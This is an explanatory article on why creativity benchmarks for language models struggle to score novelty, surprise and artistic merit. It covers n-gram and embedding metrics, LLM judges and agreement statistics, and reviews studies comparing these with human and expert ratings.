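# Why novelty, surprise and artistic merit are hard to score automatically, and what this means for benchmarks

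## What are novelty, surprise and artistic merit, and how are they scored?

A creativity benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, such as writing a short story from a prompt, that researchers give to several AI systems to compare how creative their output is. Most of these systems are large language models (LLMs), programs that learn to produce text from very large amounts of existing text. A benchmark in mathematics or programming can compare an answer with a known solution, or run the code to see whether it works. A story has no correct answer, so a creativity benchmark has to score it another way. Novelty, surprise and artistic merit are three of the qualities the score should reflect, and they are especially hard to measure.

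### Definitions

Psychologists who study creativity mostly rely on the "standard definition", which Mark Runco and Garrett Jaeger gave its usual wording in 2012: "Creativity requires both originality and effectiveness" (quoted in Abraham, 2023, *Why the Standard Definition of Creativity Fails to Capture the Creative Act*). Other researchers write "novel" or "unusual" for the first term, and "useful", "valuable" or "appropriate" for the second. The second condition excludes things that are merely original, such as a random string of letters. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Creativity* (2023), many scholars regard Kant, who warned of "original nonsense", as a forerunner of the definition.

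A creativity score also depends on how originality and usefulness are combined. Simonton (2012), in *Taking the U.S. Patent Office Criteria Seriously*, considers two bad inventions. An airplane made of cinderblocks is highly original but can't fly, and a wheel reinvented in the twenty-first century works perfectly but isn't original. Both would score well if creativity were the sum of originality and usefulness, so Simonton multiplies them instead, which makes the whole score zero if either is zero. Kim and Runco (2026), in *Quantifying the Standard Definition of Creativity*, keep the multiplication but object to its effect in the middle of the scale, where two ratings of 0.5 give a product of only 0.25. They propose a geometric mean, which gives √(0.5 × 0.5) = 0.5 and still falls to zero when either rating does. A benchmark that averages a novelty score and a quality score follows the additive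 rule, so a system can make up for incoherent stories by making them stranger.

In *Creativity in a Nutshell*, the philosopher Margaret Boden says that creative ideas must be "new, surprising, and valuable". She distinguishes two meanings of "new". An idea is psychologically creative (P-creative) if it is new to the person who has it, and historically creative (H-creative) if, as far as anyone knows, nobody has had it before. If a twelve-year-old girl who has never read *Macbeth* compares sleep with someone knitting up a ravelled sleeve, her idea is P-creative but not H-creative, because Shakespeare had it first.

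Benchmarks mostly try to measure novelty in something like the historical sense, but none can check a work against everything made before it. In practice, they measure how far a work departs from a stated body of earlier or ordinary work, called the reference set. The choice of set can decide the result. The girl's metaphor counts as new if the set is her classmates' essays, but not if it is the collected works of Shakespeare.

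Surprise is how far a work violates what an informed reader or viewer expected. Boden describes three sources of it. An idea may simply be improbable, like a 100-to-1 outsider winning the Derby. It may fit a familiar style although nobody had noticed that the style allowed it. Or it may seem impossible until somebody changes the rules of the style, as Schoenberg did when he dropped the requirement that a piece of music begin and end in the same key. Improbability is statistical, so a formula can measure it, but a reader has to know the style to recognise an unnoticed possibility or a broken rule.

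Kim and Runco treat surprise as an optional criterion, but Simonton argues for including it, using an example from physics. The Lorentz–FitzGerald contraction and Einstein's special relativity both explained why the Michelson–Morley experiment failed to detect the ether, the medium in which physicists thought light travelled. Their equations are equivalent, so Simonton counts them as equally novel and useful. But the contraction stayed within classical physics, whereas Einstein challenged some of its central premises, and only a score that includes surprise can distinguish them. The drawback is that surprise depends on the person who experiences it. *Subjective semantic surprise resulting from divided attention biases evaluations* argues that raters can evaluate the same idea differently because their experience differed when they encountered it.

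Artistic merit is the form that value takes in the arts. It means a work's worth as art, as judged by people who know its form well, and it is the most disputed of the three. Boden herself conceded, in a passage Abraham quotes, that aesthetic values are hard to recognise and even harder to put into words. The psychologist Robert Weisberg would remove value from the definition because judgments of value change over the centuries, and any classification based on them would change too. Anthony Brandt, another critic Abraham discusses, adds that experts in the arts disagree with one another and change their minds, and that in art novelty is sometimes what gives a work its value. These are serious objections, but without value in the definition, rare responses that come from ignorance, randomness or delusion would count as creative, and a benchmark could not be used to distinguish creative writing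 from odd writing.

Some definitions would exclude machines. Kim and Runco allow for an intentionality term that sets the score of any purely AI-generated work to zero. Benchmark builders avoid that dispute by scoring the product regardless of who or what made it.

Comparisons for sleep show that novelty, surprise and artistic merit can each occur without the other two. The line in *Macbeth* about the ravelled sleeve is neither new nor unexpected to a reader who knows the play, but it is still very good. If a poem compares sleep with a different kitchen appliance in every line and reaches the bread slicer in line twelve, that comparison may well be new, but by then the reader expects something of the kind, and it illuminates nothing about sleep. If a mattress catalogue prints "Sleep is the brother of death," the sentence will surprise customers, but the comparison is as old as Homer and does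 nothing for the catalogue. Two qualities can also occur without the third, as in "Sleep is the Tuesday of vinegar ladders," which is new and surprising but worthless. It lacks, in Boden's terms, an intelligible path between the ideas. Sleep restores a person roughly as knitting restores a sleeve, but vinegar ladders have no such connection to sleep.

### Ways of scoring

The most direct scoring method is to have people read each work and rate it, often on a scale from 1 to 5, for creativity as a whole or for separate qualities. Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026), in *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*, collected human ratings of 200 short stories on eleven dimensions, including novelty, surprise and value. Users of the Reddit forum WritingPrompts wrote half of the stories, and five LLMs wrote the rest. Raters may be experts with long practice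 in the field, such as published writers, or they may be students, volunteers or paid online workers. The phrase "human judgment" covers all of these, so it helps to check who the raters were in each study.

A text metric is a score that a fixed formula computes from the words, with no judge involved. One of the simplest divides the number of different words in a text by the total number of words, as a measure of variety. Perplexity, which researchers often use as a stand-in for surprise, is more elaborate. A language model reads the text and assigns a probability to each successive token (a word or part of a word), given everything before it. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative logarithm of those probabilities:

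perplexity = exp( −(1/N) × Σ ln P(token | preceding tokens) )

Here N is the number of tokens. A perplexity of 20 means the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. Perplexity captures only the improbability in Boden's account of surprise, and a typing error can raise it just as a witty phrase can.

An LLM judge is a language model that researchers prompt to act as the rater, often with a rubric, which is a set of written criteria. In pointwise judging, the model receives one work and returns a score. In pairwise judging, which *Fairness or Fluency* (2026) examines, it receives two texts and picks the better one. Pairwise judging avoids having to decide what a 4 out of 5 means, but comparing every pair among 100 stories takes 4,950 comparisons, and the verdict may depend on which story comes first in the prompt.

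A reward model also gives each work a score, but it learns to do so from recorded preferences. Fein, Russo and colleagues (2025), in *LitBench*, trained theirs on 43,827 pairs of stories from WritingPrompts, treating the story with clearly more upvotes as the preferred one. They kept a pair only if the more popular story was also the later one, since an earlier story has had longer to collect votes. They also balanced the pairs for length, because the longer story had won about 65% of the time. During training the model assigns a score *r* to each story in a pair, and the procedure adjusts the model so as to reduce the following loss:

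loss = −log σ( r_chosen − r_rejected )

The function σ turns any difference in scores into a probability between 0 and 1. If the two stories have equal scores, the model in effect gives the preferred story a 50% chance of winning, and the loss is 0.69. If the preferred story leads by two points, the chance rises to 88% and the loss falls to 0.13. After training on thousands of pairs, the model gives higher scores to the kind of stories that readers upvoted.

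The usual test for a reward model or a pairwise judge is its accuracy on pairs of texts it has not seen. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) tests seven reward models and fourteen LLM judges this way, and counts a reward model as correct when it gives the higher score to the text that people chose. Random guessing would score 50%. The best model that Fein and colleagues trained reached 78%, against 73% for the strongest untrained LLM judge in their comparison. Their model predicts the preferences of Reddit voters, which may or may not coincide with artistic merit.

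Automatic scoring is attractive because it can cover far more text than human graders can. *CreativityPrism* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark that sorts its scores into quality, novelty and diversity, describes human grading as prohibitively expensive, hard to replicate at scale and too slow for a field in which new models appear nearly every week. In *The Effects of Incremental Instruction Delivery on Language-Model Creative Writing*, Singh, Eyasir and colleagues (2026) tested whether LLMs write worse stories when users reveal their requirements one at a time. LLM judges scored all 1,920 of the resulting stories on up to five qualities, while the three human volunteers in the main rating study scored 100.

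Automatic scores are also easier to repeat than human ratings. Anyone who runs the same formula on the same text gets the same number, and another laboratory can rerun an LLM judge with the original prompt, but nobody can bring back the same volunteers in the same frame of mind. Tutone and colleagues note, however, that text metrics work at a lower level of abstraction than a reader does, and that LLM judges are useful only on the assumption that they evaluate roughly as people do.

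### Reliability and validity

Repeatability is a form of reliability, which is how consistently a measurement gives the same result. Validity is how well a score measures the quality it is named after. A score can be reliable without being valid. For example, the ratio of different words to total words is perfectly reliable, because computing it again on the same text always gives the same result. But it has no validity as a measure of artistic merit, since it would stay the same if all the words of *Macbeth* were shuffled into random order.

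LLM judges can also be more consistent on questions where they agree less with people. Singh and colleagues had an LLM compare 30 pairs of stories, then swapped the order of the stories in each pair and asked again. The judge gave the same verdict both times in 83.3% of pairs for creative quality and 76.7% for following the user's instructions. However, it agreed with a human reader in only 40.0% of pairs for creative quality, compared with 63.3% for instructions. The exact percentages deserve little weight because there were only 30 pairs and one reader for each, but anyone who checked only for consistency would have drawn the wrong conclusion about which score to trust.

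Low reliability is enough to discredit a score, even without comparing it with human judgments. *Rethinking Creativity Evaluation* (2025) reports cases in which LLM judges gave contradictory verdicts on the same solution depending only on how it was phrased, so at least one verdict in each case must be wrong.

### Measuring agreement

A figure such as "80% agreement" means little until one knows how much agreement luck would produce. Kappa corrects for this. Suppose two raters each sort 100 stories into "original" and "not original", with these invented results:

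| | Rater B: original | Rater B: not original | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Rater A: original** | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| **Rater A: not original** | 10 | 60 | 70 |
| **Total** | 30 | 70 | 100 |

The raters agree on 20 + 60 = 80 stories, so observed agreement is 0.80. Each of them calls 30% of the stories original. If they did so at random, both would say "original" in 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of cases and "not original" in 0.7 × 0.7 = 49%, which makes 0.58 in all. Kappa is the agreement beyond chance as a share of the most that was possible:

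κ = (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) ≈ 0.52

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement at chance level. The correction for chance matters most when one answer is much more common than the other. If a program that labels every story "not original" replaced Rater B, it would still agree with Rater A 70% of the time. Chance agreement would also be 70%, so kappa would be zero.

For scales with several steps, researchers use a weighted kappa, which counts a disagreement between 4 and 5 as smaller than one between 1 and 5. In the pairwise test by Singh and colleagues, weighted kappa between judge and reader was 0.544 for following instructions and 0.078, barely above chance, for creative quality. Kappa can also measure agreement between machines. In *One Model, Many Modes* (2026), several LLM judges rated 950 responses for novelty, and three of them agreed closely, with weighted kappas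 of 0.81 to 0.82. This is good evidence of reliability but weak evidence of validity, because the comparison included no people and LLMs may well make the same mistakes.

Krippendorff's alpha extends the idea to more than two raters. It equals 1 minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement, so it too is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. Among the three volunteers who rated 100 stories for Singh and colleagues, alpha was 0.232 for craft and 0.036 for originality. Their agreement on originality was hardly better than chance, so any one volunteer's ratings are a poor standard for judging a machine.

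A rank correlation measures how closely two sets of scores agree on the order of the same works. It runs from 1 (identical order) through 0 (no relation) to −1 (reverse order), and the common versions are Spearman's and Kendall's. Rank correlations ignore leniency, so a judge who scores every story one point higher than a human rater can still correlate perfectly with that rater. When Singh and colleagues compared pointwise LLM scores with the average of their three volunteers, Spearman's correlation was 0.63 for structure and 0.44 for originality. This looks much better than the pairwise result, but part of the improvement may come from averaging three readers, which cancels out some of their individual differences.

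The LLM judge that Tutone and colleagues tested gave all 100 AI-written stories 5 out of 5 for creativity, while human raters averaged 3.27. Because the judge's scores were identical, they don't rank the stories, and a rank correlation can't be calculated from them.

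## Can novelty be computed by comparing a text with earlier texts?

Most text metrics for novelty compare a new text with a corpus, a stored collection of earlier texts, and give it a high score if the two have little in common. A computer can tell almost perfectly whether a string of words occurs in the corpus, but it is much harder to tell whether an idea does. Tests with professional writers also suggest that new wording is only a weak sign of creativity.

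### N-gram novelty and the Creativity Index

An n-gram is a run of n consecutive words. N-gram novelty is the share of a text's n-grams that the corpus does not contain:

n-gram novelty = (n-grams in the text that are absent from the corpus) / (all n-grams in the text)

Suppose the corpus consists of two sentences, "Sleep is the brother of death" and "Theft is the brother of debt." The new sentence is "Sleep is the brother of debt," which makes a comparison found in neither, that lost sleep has to be paid back like borrowed money. With n = 3, the sentence contains four n-grams, "sleep is the", "is the brother", "the brother of" and "brother of debt". All four occur in the corpus, so its novelty is 0/4 = 0. Its four-word and five-word runs also occur there, so the score stays at 0 until n = 6, when the only n-gram is the whole sentence.

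Two other sentences do better at n = 3:

| New sentence | Three-word runs | Absent from corpus | Novelty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sleep is the brother of debt | 4 | 0 | 0% |
| Slumber and mortality are siblings | 3 | 3 | 100% |
| Sleep is the Tuesday of vinegar ladders | 5 | 4 | 80% |

A paraphrase of an idea already in the corpus scores highest, and nonsense scores almost as high. A real corpus is vastly larger, which changes the scores but not what the formula counts.

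The result also depends on n. Merrill, Elazar and Smith (2024), in *Evaluating n-Gram Novelty of Language Models Using Rusty-DAWG*, compared text from Pythia-12B, an open language model, with human writing. They used the model's training data as the corpus and counted tokens instead of words. The model produced more new two-token sequences than people did (8% against 5%) but fewer new ten-token sequences (93% against 98%). The ranking reversed at a length of about four tokens.

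The best-known metric of this kind, the Creativity Index, combines several lengths. Lu, Sclar and colleagues (2024), in *AI as Humanity's Salieri*, start from "L-uniqueness", the share of words in a text that belong to no matching run of L or more words. The index adds up these shares. In the configuration that Tutone and colleagues describe as standard, L runs from 5 to 12:

Creativity Index = U₅ + U₆ + … + U₁₂

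The vinegar sentence illustrates the calculation with shorter runs. It shares only one run of three or more words with the two-sentence corpus, "sleep is the". That run covers three of the sentence's seven words, so U₃ = 4/7 ≈ 0.57. No run of four words matches, so U₄ = 1.

Lu and colleagues compared texts with RedPajama, a corpus of 900 million web documents. On average, professional writers and historical figures scored 66.2% higher than LLMs such as ChatGPT and LLaMA 2. Classic literature scored 21.6% higher than young adult fiction, and *The Hunger Games* scored 35.4% higher than *Twilight*. These rankings look plausible, but a text can also score well because it is nonsensical.

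Padmakumar, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Memorization*, demonstrated this by raising the temperature of the open model OLMo-7B from 0.5 to 2.0. Temperature is a setting that makes a model choose improbable words more often. As it rose, the share of unseen n-grams climbed steadily, but beyond a certain point the quality of the output deteriorated. Their remedy is to take the harmonic mean of originality (*o*) and quality (*q*), both on a scale from 0 to 1:

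novelty = 2 × o × q / (o + q)

A text with an originality of 0.9 and a quality of 0.1 gets only 0.18, so nonsense no longer scores highest. However, this remedy depends on the accuracy of the LLM judge that scores quality, GPT-4o, whose ratings correlated with human ones at between 0.53 and 0.62 on the three tasks.

### Perplexity and embedding distance

Perplexity, whose formula is in the previous section, implicitly compares a text with the scoring model's training data. A model that has seen a line of *Macbeth* many times gives it a low perplexity, even though the line may surprise a reader who has never seen it. Perplexity is also an average over tokens, so it can miss a plot surprise such as "The butler was innocent", which may overturn a whole detective story using only ordinary words. *Rethinking Creativity Evaluation* points out that perplexity began as a measure of fluency, for which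 a low score is good. Creativity researchers instead treat a high score as good.

Embedding distance tries to get past the wording. An embedding model converts a text into a vector, a long list of numbers, in such a way that texts with similar meanings have vectors pointing in similar directions. Cosine similarity measures how closely two directions agree. It is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they are at right angles:

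cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| × |v|)

*LLM Review* (2026) computes novelty as 1 minus the highest cosine similarity between a generated sentence and any passage in a reference corpus. This should give the slumber sentence a low score, since a good embedding model gives synonyms similar vectors.

A measure of distance between two texts still leaves open how to compare one text with many. *Can LLM Agents Discover?* (2026), which studies AI systems that write machine-learning code, tries several rules, including the distance to the nearest earlier attempt and the average distance to all of them. These two rules can give very different results. Suppose three earlier works point in one direction and a fourth points at right angles to them. A new work that points the same way as the fourth is at distance 0 from it, so the nearest-neighbour rule treats the new work as a copy. But it is at distance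 1 from each of the other three, so its average distance is (1 + 1 + 1 + 0)/4 = 0.75, and the averaging rule treats it as quite original.

Embedding distance is a well-supported measure of novelty for short responses. In one study in *Automating creativity assessment with SemDis*, a combined score from five embedding models correlated with human novelty ratings at 0.73, and the best single model reached 0.84. The combined score correlated less strongly with creativity ratings, at 0.49. One likely reason is that novelty and appropriateness correlated at −0.63, so more novel responses tended to be less appropriate. *LLM Review* similarly warns that a larger distance in stories may reflect randomness instead of better writing.

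A program can also produce large distances without any creativity. The Divergent Association Task asks people to name ten nouns that differ from one another as much as possible, and scores the average embedding distance between the words. In *Do Semantic Distance Tests Actually Predict Creativity in LLMs?*, Schapiro, Gladstone and colleagues (2026) wrote a simple algorithm that picks distant words one after another. It scored 94.1, against averages of 78.4 for people and 81.1 for LLMs. GPT-5.4, the LLM with the highest score, used "quasar" in 39 of its 40 answers. Even so, of the four word-association tests compared in the paper, the Divergent Association Task best predicted how LLMs rank on creative-writing benchmarks.

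### The choice of reference set

The Creativity Index can score famous texts too low, because its reference corpus may contain the texts themselves or later writing that borrows from them. A work in the corpus scores zero, because every run of words in it matches. Lu and colleagues therefore removed all documents containing copies, quotations or citations of the work they were scoring. They did not remove imitations, so a work could still score lower because later writers borrowed its phrases.

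A corpus can also be too old. RedPajama ends two years before GPT-4's training data does, and GPT-4 also learned from private data, so its text would look more original than it is. Lu and colleagues switched to a corpus of text generated by three other LLMs, and human novelists then scored 30.3% higher than GPT-4. But the new score measures how far a text departs from LLM output rather than from the web, and people would probably do well on it whether or not their stories are good.

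Changing the reference set may reverse a finding. Lu and colleagues found that training LLMs on human preferences lowered their Creativity Index by an average of 30.1%. By contrast, Padmakumar and colleagues found that the share of unseen five-token sequences in OLMo-7B's lines of poetry rose from 41% to 71% after the additional training that turns a raw model into an assistant. They suggest that the results may differ because they compared the output with the model's own training data, whereas Lu and colleagues used a general web corpus. Padmakumar and colleagues tested only one pair of models, so this explanation remains a conjecture.

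*Rethinking Creativity Evaluation* shows the size of the effect more clearly by scoring the same film plots against two corpora. At L = 5, plots by LLMs had an average L-uniqueness of 0.47 against Pile-val, and plots by people had 0.48 against Dolma. Comparing these two scores would make people and machines seem about equally original, but within each corpus people led by about 0.2. The range of L also matters. On Dolma, averaging over lengths from 5 to 11 reduced the human lead from 0.22 to 0.09.

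*GENIE* (2026) lets users specify a reference set of texts, then measures how far a story departs from that set in plot, setting, style and other features. An LLM answers the same questions about every story, such as questions about its setting, and another LLM rates how similar the answers are. This brings the comparison closer to ideas, and in the paper's tests paraphrasing a story did not significantly change its scores. However, incoherent stories can still have "artificially high novelty" unless a separate filter removes them first.

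### What professional writers judged creative

The most direct test of n-gram novelty is *Death of the Novel(ty)* (Saakyan, Kim and colleagues, 2025), in which 26 professional writers judged individual expressions. The writers had trained in leading US creative-writing programmes or were published authors with a master's degree in writing or literature. They read 50 passages of about 400 words from fiction in *The New Yorker* and 50 passages with similar content by the open models OLMo and OLMo-2. A smaller follow-up added ten passages by GPT-5 and Claude 4.1.

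A writer judged whether each highlighted expression made sense on its own, made sense in context, and was novel. An expression counted as creative only if it met all three conditions. Saakyan and colleagues collected 8,618 of these annotations, covering 2,783 different expressions. They then measured n-gram novelty with a version of perplexity that uses counts from the OLMo models' training data. For each word, this method finds the longest run of preceding words that occurs in the data, then calculates the share of those occurrences that are followed by that word.

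Writers judged expressions in the top quarter for n-gram novelty not creative about 91% of the time, and 79% of the different expressions in that quarter were not judged creative by any writer who saw them. One expression from GPT-5, a whisper "that embarrassed the chairs", had very high n-gram novelty but made no sense in its context. The opposite error was also common, as about 25% of the creative expressions had below-average perplexity. One was "That's the bottom of the heart, where blood gathers," which a writer praised for joining the act of writing to the body.

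The 91% partly reflects how rare creative expressions are in any prose, since the writers marked only about 7% of the highlighted expressions as novel. Still, a rise of one standard deviation in n-gram novelty nearly doubled the odds that a writer would call an expression creative (an odds ratio of 1.96, where 1 would mean no relation). Using the metric to pick out creative phrases would therefore work better than chance, but about nine in ten of the picks would be wrong.

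The writers may not have agreed very closely. The study reports an average kappa of 0.78 for novelty, using a variant that sets chance agreement on a yes-or-no question at 50%. When "yes" is this rare, the variant gives high values even for random answers. Two raters who each marked a random 7% of expressions would reach about 0.74. The finding that no writer chose most of the high-scoring expressions is therefore more reliable than any one writer's judgments.

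The most troublesome result for benchmarks is that higher n-gram novelty lowered the odds that an expression made sense in context in machine-written passages, but had no detectable effect in human-written ones. Each additional standard deviation of novelty lowered those odds by about 16% for OLMo and 38% for OLMo-2. A human passage and a machine passage with the same novelty score can therefore differ in quality. The follow-up with GPT-5 and Claude 4.1 pointed in the same direction, but it was too small to establish whether the result holds for stronger models.

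Saakyan and colleagues also tested whether LLM judges could do better. They asked models to find the expressions the writers had marked, and scored their answers with F1, which is high only if a model finds most of the marked expressions and adds few others. Given some examples, GPT-5 scored 41.3 out of 100 for novel expressions, against 9.6 for random selection. It did much worse at finding expressions that failed in context, scoring 13.5 against 2.3 for random selection.

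They then applied the GPT-5 judge to new material, imitations of famous authors by trained writers and by LLMs. Three expert writers had already compared the human imitations with the LLM ones. The judge counted the novel expressions in each passage, and the difference in counts, adjusted for length, predicted which passage the experts preferred (odds ratio 1.88). This is evidence in favour of LLM judges, because the judge had no access to those preferences. But the Creativity Index predicted the experts' choices almost as well (odds ratio 1.66), and adding the judge's scores to it improved the prediction only slightly, by an amount that could be due to chance.

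### Results in three domains

If a metric measures creativity in general, it should work on more than fiction. *Rethinking Creativity Evaluation* tests metrics on pairs of creative and uncreative examples from three domains. For creative writing, it compares 150 film plots by people with 150 by LLMs. Human annotators judged the human plot more creative in 88 of 100 sampled pairs. For problem-solving, it compares unconventional uses of everyday objects with conventional solutions, and for research, the introductions of 513 accepted and 513 rejected papers from a machine-learning conference, matched for soundness and presentation.

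Alongside the Creativity Index and perplexity, the study includes an LLM judge and a metric called syntactic templates. The template metric replaces words with their parts of speech and looks for recurring sentence patterns. A lower percentage therefore indicates more original sentence structure, whereas on the other three metrics a higher score should mean more creativity. The averages were as follows, with the creative group first:

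| Metric | Film plots (human / LLM) | Problem-solving (unconventional / conventional) | Research (accepted / rejected) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creativity Index | 0.72 / 0.53 | 0.76 / 0.75 | 0.71 / 0.71 |
| Perplexity | 7.03 / 7.36 | 13.98 / 14.11 | 8.62 / 8.50 |
| Texts with a common template | 77.3% / 96.7% | 38.7% / 31.9% | 54.6% / 63.2% |
| LLM judge | 2.69 / 2.02 | 3.02 / 2.60 | 2.84 / 2.85 |

The Creativity Index clearly separated the creative and uncreative groups of film plots but failed to separate the groups in the other two domains. Perplexity scores for the two groups overlapped almost completely in all three domains. Template scores favoured the creative group for plots and papers but the uncreative group for problem-solving. The LLM judge separated the groups' average scores for plots and solutions but not for papers. It also classified individual plots poorly. When the study required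 at least 4 out of 5 for both logic and originality, only 3 of the 150 human plots passed.

The Creativity Index may have separated creative film plots from uncreative ones by detecting machine text rather than creativity, because people wrote all the creative plots and LLMs wrote all the uncreative ones. Lu and colleagues showed that the index detects machine text very well, outperforming the leading specialised detectors in most of their tests. In problem-solving, where both kinds of solution had been rephrased in a consistent style, the index found almost no difference between unconventional and conventional ideas. Its failure on research papers is weaker evidence against it, because reviewers reject papers for many reasons, so acceptance is a rough label for creativity.

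The metrics also give conflicting results on the same texts. For film plots, the Creativity Index ranks people above LLMs, while perplexity ranks LLMs slightly above people. The conflict was sharpest in an experiment that kept the plots the same and changed only the wording, by using three summaries of each film from the websites Wikipedia, Movie Spoiler and Movie Pooper. The Movie Pooper summaries were the least original by the Creativity Index (0.65, against 0.72 for Wikipedia) but by far the most original by the share that contained a common template (5%, against 70% for Wikipedia). The LLM judge's average scores stayed between 2.65 and 2.85, so on this test the wording affected them less than it affected the text metrics.

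A metric built to compare concepts did no better. To compute this "Semantic Novelty Score", the researchers had an LLM extract five core concepts from each text, then averaged the embedding distances between them. On small samples, unconventional and conventional solutions both scored 0.402, and rejected papers scored slightly higher than accepted ones.

### Naming metrics for what they measure

Much of this criticism does not apply if researchers make narrower claims. Merrill and colleagues say that they measure "verbatim novelty", and n-grams are the right tool for that. They found, for example, that 2.4% of the documents set aside for testing in a large training corpus also appeared in the part used for training. Such findings matter for copyright disputes and honest testing, and they require no theory of creativity. Template counts are useful in a similar way. *Rethinking Creativity Evaluation*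 used them to show that LLM plots repeatedly introduced a twist with the phrase that somebody's life "takes a turn". These scores would be both reliable and valid if they had names such as "lexical rarity" or "repeated sentence patterns".

Even under a modest name, the score belongs in a creativity benchmark only if there is evidence that lexical rarity goes with creativity, and that evidence is mixed. Saakyan and colleagues found a real but weak relation for single expressions, whereas Tutone and colleagues found near-zero correlations for whole stories. The novelty metrics in CreativityPrism also correlate only weakly with one another, so they are unlikely to all measure the same quality. *One Model, Many Modes* uses n-gram and embedding scores but calls them "heuristic proxies", and warns that better scores do not by themselves establish that people would find the output more creative.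 Readers lose that warning when a benchmark averages such scores into a total called "creativity".

Merrill and colleagues suggest that verbatim novelty could serve as an upper limit on novelty of meaning, since text that repeats earlier words probably repeats their meaning too. This is reasonable for long sequences: when Pythia-12B reproduced 64 tokens of a standard software licence, a non-expert could tell that the passage was not new. It fails for short ones, as the sentence about sleep and debt shows, because people express most new ideas in familiar phrases. N-gram metrics are therefore better suited to ruling out copied text than to ranking other texts by novelty.

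## Can a language model judge how creative a story is?

An LLM judge reads the whole story, so it could in principle detect an unearned ending or a tired idea, which a word count cannot. Researchers have compared such judges with human readers since at least 2023. They have mostly found weak agreement on creativity and better agreement on narrower qualities such as detail, but few of the studies compared strong recent models with expert readers.

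### The Torrance Test of Creative Writing

*Art or Artifice?* (Chakrabarty, Laban and colleagues, 2023), an early and detailed study, adapted the Torrance test, a psychological test of creative thinking, to fiction. The original test scores people's answers for fluency (how many ideas), flexibility (how varied), originality and elaboration (how detailed). Eight experts, mostly teachers and students of creative writing, suggested 126 ways to apply these four criteria to short stories, and the researchers condensed them into 14 yes-or-no tests. One test is whether the ending feels "natural and earned", and another is whether the story avoids clichés. A story's score is the number of tests it passes.

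Ten other experts then applied the tests to 48 stories. Four of them taught creative writing at universities, two were literary agents, and four were writers with master's degrees in fiction or poetry. Twelve stories came from *The New Yorker*. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 1.3 each wrote 12 more of similar length, working from one-sentence plot summaries of the magazine stories. Three experts judged each story without knowing its source. The magazine stories passed 84.7% of the tests on average, compared with 30.0% for Claude's stories, 27.9% for GPT-4's and 8.7% for GPT-3.5's.

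An expert needed about half an hour per story, at a cost of $20, so Chakrabarty and colleagues also tried the three models as judges. Each prompt first asked for evidence, such as a list of details that appeal to the five senses, and then for a yes or no. The table compares GPT-4's answers with the majority vote of the experts on four of the tests:

| Test | *New Yorker* stories passing | GPT-4 stories passing | Kappa among experts | Kappa, GPT-4 judge and experts |
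|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free of clichés | 91.7% | 44.4% | 0.40 | 0.31 |
| Earned ending | 91.7% | 19.4% | 0.48 | 0.02 |
| Original theme | 75.0% | 19.4% | 0.66 | −0.01 |
| Meaning below the surface | 88.9% | 11.1% | 0.66 | 0.00 |
| Average of all 14 tests | 84.7% | 27.9% | 0.41 | 0.035 |

GPT-3.5 and Claude also averaged close to zero. On the two tests where the experts agreed most, GPT-4's answers were no better than chance, so disagreement among the experts can't explain its failure. A judge could have gotten a respectable kappa on many of the tests just by answering yes for the twelve magazine stories and no for the rest, but none of the models did that well.

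All three models are long out of date, so the result is a baseline and doesn't show how well current models judge stories. Chakrabarty and colleagues acknowledge that the tests are also biased. The experts who proposed them came from literary fiction, and a question that rewards originality of form may undervalue a good story in a strict traditional form.

### A newer judge and 200 short stories

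In 2026 Tutone and colleagues compared a newer judge, Meta's open-weight model Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, with ordinary readers. They chose 100 human stories at random from the WritingPrompts forum. Five models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek-V3.2, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 and Mistral Large 3) each wrote 20 stories from other prompts on the forum. The judge scored eleven qualities, each in a separate request, so that a high mark for fluency would not influence the mark for originality.

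The human raters were 115 volunteers, including professors, students and people with no academic background, not a panel of experienced writers or editors. They gave 441 ratings, or about 2.2 per story. Of the volunteers, 105 were native Italian speakers. The website offered every story in English and Italian, and Gemini 3 Pro translated the human stories. Anyone who read a human story in Italian was therefore reading machine-translated prose, which may have made human and machine stories seem more alike.

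Neither the volunteers nor the judge knew who had written a story. Their average scores out of 5 for six of the qualities were:

| Quality | Volunteers, human stories | Volunteers, machine stories | Judge, human stories | Judge, machine stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creativity | 3.16 | 3.27 | 4.90 | 5.00 |
| Novelty | 3.03 | 3.18 | 4.20 | 4.90 |
| Surprise | 3.20 | 3.07 | 4.77 | 4.90 |
| Value | 2.90 | 3.08 | 4.65 | 5.00 |
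| Elaboration | 3.17 | 3.54 | 4.86 | 5.00 |
| Authenticity | 3.27 | 3.50 | 4.42 | 4.97 |

The volunteers scored the two groups similarly, rating the machine stories significantly higher only on elaboration and authenticity. The judge rated the machine stories significantly higher on all eleven qualities.

A judge that is too generous to machines might still rank human stories sensibly. Tutone and colleagues tested this with Kendall's tau, a rank correlation based on whether two raters put each pair of stories in the same order. For the human stories, tau between the judge and the volunteers was 0.31 for elaboration, 0.23 for creativity and 0.01 for surprise. Without ties, this would mean that they agreed on the order of about 66%, 62% and 51% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. But there were many ties, since the judge's average of 4.90 for creativity is possible only if it gave most stories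 a 5.

The seven text metrics in the study did no better as substitutes for readers. They were the Creativity Index, perplexity, a measure of varied vocabulary, the average embedding distance between a story's sentences, and three measures of repeated sentence structure. The Creativity Index correlated at only 0.07 with the volunteers' creativity scores, and perplexity correlated weakly and negatively with almost every quality. The strongest positive correlation, 0.29, was between repetitive sentence structure and elaboration.

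The study is good evidence against using this judge to score short amateur fiction, but weaker evidence about LLM judges in general. Tutone and colleagues tested only one judge and note that proprietary models may behave differently. The human averages are also noisy, with only about two ratings per story, so even an excellent judge could not have matched them closely.

The choice of raters can matter just as much. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) compared one LLM judge with two groups who had rated the same 1,600 news summaries. The judge's scores had an average correlation of 0.55 with three experts but only 0.04 with five paid online workers, even though the workers agreed well with one another. News summaries are not fiction, but a low correlation with volunteers does not rule out a higher one with experts.

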